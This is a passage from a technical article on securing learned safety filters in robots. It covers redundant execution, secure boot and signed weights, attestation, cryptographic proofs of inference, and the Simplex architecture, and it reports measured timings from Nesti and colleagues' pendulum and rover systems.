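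Running the filter twice would catch that error if only one copy had it. For a network with a few thousand weights, this takes little computation and is probably the best option. The copies should run on different circuits, since a permanent defect could spoil both results in the same way. They should also add numbers in the same order, or rounding will make them disagree even when neither has a fault. Xie and colleagues mention methods that use less computation by checking each matrix multiplication, but these often have to repeat the calculation after an error, which may make the filter miss its deadline.

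*Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) adapts a network's weights during training so that random bit flips do less damage. Designers then have to verify the new weights, and they still need a way to detect the faults the network does not tolerate.

### Showing which program ran

An attacker can change the filter without damaging any component. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), an article sponsored by the security company VicOne, describes a Bluetooth attack disclosed in September 2025 that gave outsiders full control of the software on some four-legged and humanoid robots. It notes that an attacker with enough access could override motor commands or replace a network's weights.

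Secure boot makes this harder. The processor contains a small program that nobody can change and a key for checking the manufacturer's signatures. When the robot starts, this program checks the signature of the next piece of software before running it, and that piece checks the one after it, until the whole system has loaded.

The manufacturer can sign the filter's weights in the same way. It computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs that. If anyone changes a single weight, the hash no longer matches and the robot won't load the file. The signature should also cover everything else the safety proof relies on, including the compiled program, the scaling of the inputs and the threshold for V. Otherwise, an attacker could lower the threshold without changing the weights. The robot should also reject old versions, because an old filter with a known fault still has a valid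 signature.

These checks happen when the software loads, so they do not detect later changes in memory. The robot can recompute the fingerprint during operation, which takes little time for a small filter and also reveals flipped bits in the stored weights.

A trusted execution environment adds protection while the program runs. It is a part of the processor whose memory the main operating system cannot read or change. But in some designs the operating system decides when the protected program runs, so an attacker who controls the operating system can delay the filter without altering it. A timer outside the attacker's control then has to stop the robot if the filter is late.

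Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere, such as a fleet operator, check what software a robot has loaded. The operator sends a random number, and the robot's security hardware returns a signed message containing that number and fingerprints of the software. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old message.

None of these measures shows that the program is safe or that the sensor data are accurate. If the manufacturer signs a filter that overestimates V, every robot in the fleet will load it and attest to it correctly. And if someone tampers with the distance sensor so that it reports 5 m when a person is 2 m away, an intact filter will let the robot keep going. The fingerprint has to link the filter on the robot to the safety proof, so the report on the proof should state the fingerprint of the exact files the engineers verified. An operator can then compare it with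 the one the robot sends.

### Cryptographic proofs of each computation

Attestation relies on the processor's security hardware. A cryptographic proof of execution instead shows mathematically that a particular network, given a particular input, produced a particular output. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the computation or trusting the machine that did it. Some versions also keep the weights secret.

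The difficulty is the time needed to produce the proof. In *zkCNN* (2021), Liu, Xie and Zhang needed 88.3 seconds to prove one evaluation of an image network with 15 million weights. Checking the proof took another 59 ms, which alone exceeds a 50 ms control interval. Newer methods are faster, and a filter with 4,500 weights is thousands of times smaller, so its proof should take far less time. But some of the work doesn't shrink with the network, and a robot's processor is usually slower than a server. Designers should not assume that a proof will fit into a control interval without measuring it on the robot, including the slowest cases.

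A proof that arrives late can still be useful as a record. A manufacturer could store the filter's inputs and outputs with the safety records that EU rules will require of some machines. After an incident, it could produce proofs overnight for the moments leading up to it. Investigators would then know that the approved network had computed those outputs, but they would still have to check whether the inputs were correct.

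Signed software and running the filter a second time are more practical for the control loop. They take little time per decision, but the robot's owner has to trust the hardware.

### The Simplex architecture

Another approach assumes that the complex software will sometimes be late, wrong or under attack, and denies it direct control of the motors. The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, has a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one drives the machine. These correspond to a task policy, a fallback policy and a filter, except that the trusted parts also run separately from the complex software.

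Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built two such systems, each on a single chip. A hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer between several operating systems, gives each side its own processor cores and memory. One side runs Linux and the neural network. The other reads the sensors, runs the monitor and the safe controller, and sends every motor command, so the network can only propose actions.

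The first system balances a pendulum on a rotating arm. The monitor uses the angles and speeds to compute a number that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the safe controller is expected to recover. The safe controller takes over when the number reaches 1 and keeps control until the number falls below 0.1, so the system doesn't switch rapidly back and forth. The monitor also checks whether the network has sent a new command, so a missed deadline can trigger the same switch.

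Nesti and colleagues measured the time for each step 10,000 times.

| Step | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the sensors | 0.8 µs | 2.4 µs |
| Sending the state to the network | 1.7 µs | 3.7 µs |
| Reading the network's command | 1.7 µs | 3.2 µs |
| Computing the stability number | 0.2 µs | 0.4 µs |
| Deciding which controller to use | 0.1 µs | 3.1 µs |
| Whole loop, including the network | 289 µs | 3,976 µs |

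Even at their slowest, the five steps on the trusted side add up to less than 13 µs, or about 0.3% of the 4 ms control period. But the whole loop came within 24 µs of missing its deadline. At one measurement per period, 10,000 measurements cover only 40 seconds of operation. If the measurements were independent, they would be compatible with as many as four or five missed deadlines a minute, at 95% confidence. The design tolerates such misses because the trusted side can continue without the network.

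The second system is a wheeled rover that drives along corridors at up to 3 m/s. Its monitor uses only distances from a laser scanner to lower the speed limit near obstacles and stop the rover when they are very close. More than 99% of messages between the two sides made the round trip within 10 µs, a negligible part of the 100 ms control period. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within one period. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor limited the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the course.

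The isolation takes processor cores and engineering time. The pendulum's trusted side needed one of four cores, and the rover's needed two. Each sensor and motor also needs a connection that belongs to only one side. Nesti and colleagues had to revise the rover's design several times to make this work.

They also left a gap in the pendulum's monitor. It checks only the current state, so one bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires checking the predicted next state, but they skipped the prediction to save time and never saw this failure in their tests. Switching at a threshold below 1 would close the gap if the margin below 1 covered the furthest the state could move in one control period.

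Designers have to decide whether a learned safety filter runs on the trusted side or beside the task policy on Linux. If it runs on Linux, a small hand-written monitor has to protect the robot when the filter is late or corrupted. This works for the corridor robot, whose safe set has a one-line formula. For a robot with nine or more state variables, a simple monitor may be so cautious that it stops the robot in many states the learned filter would allow. In that case, the learned filter has to run on the trusted side, and Nesti and colleagues advise certifying any network before using it in the monitor.
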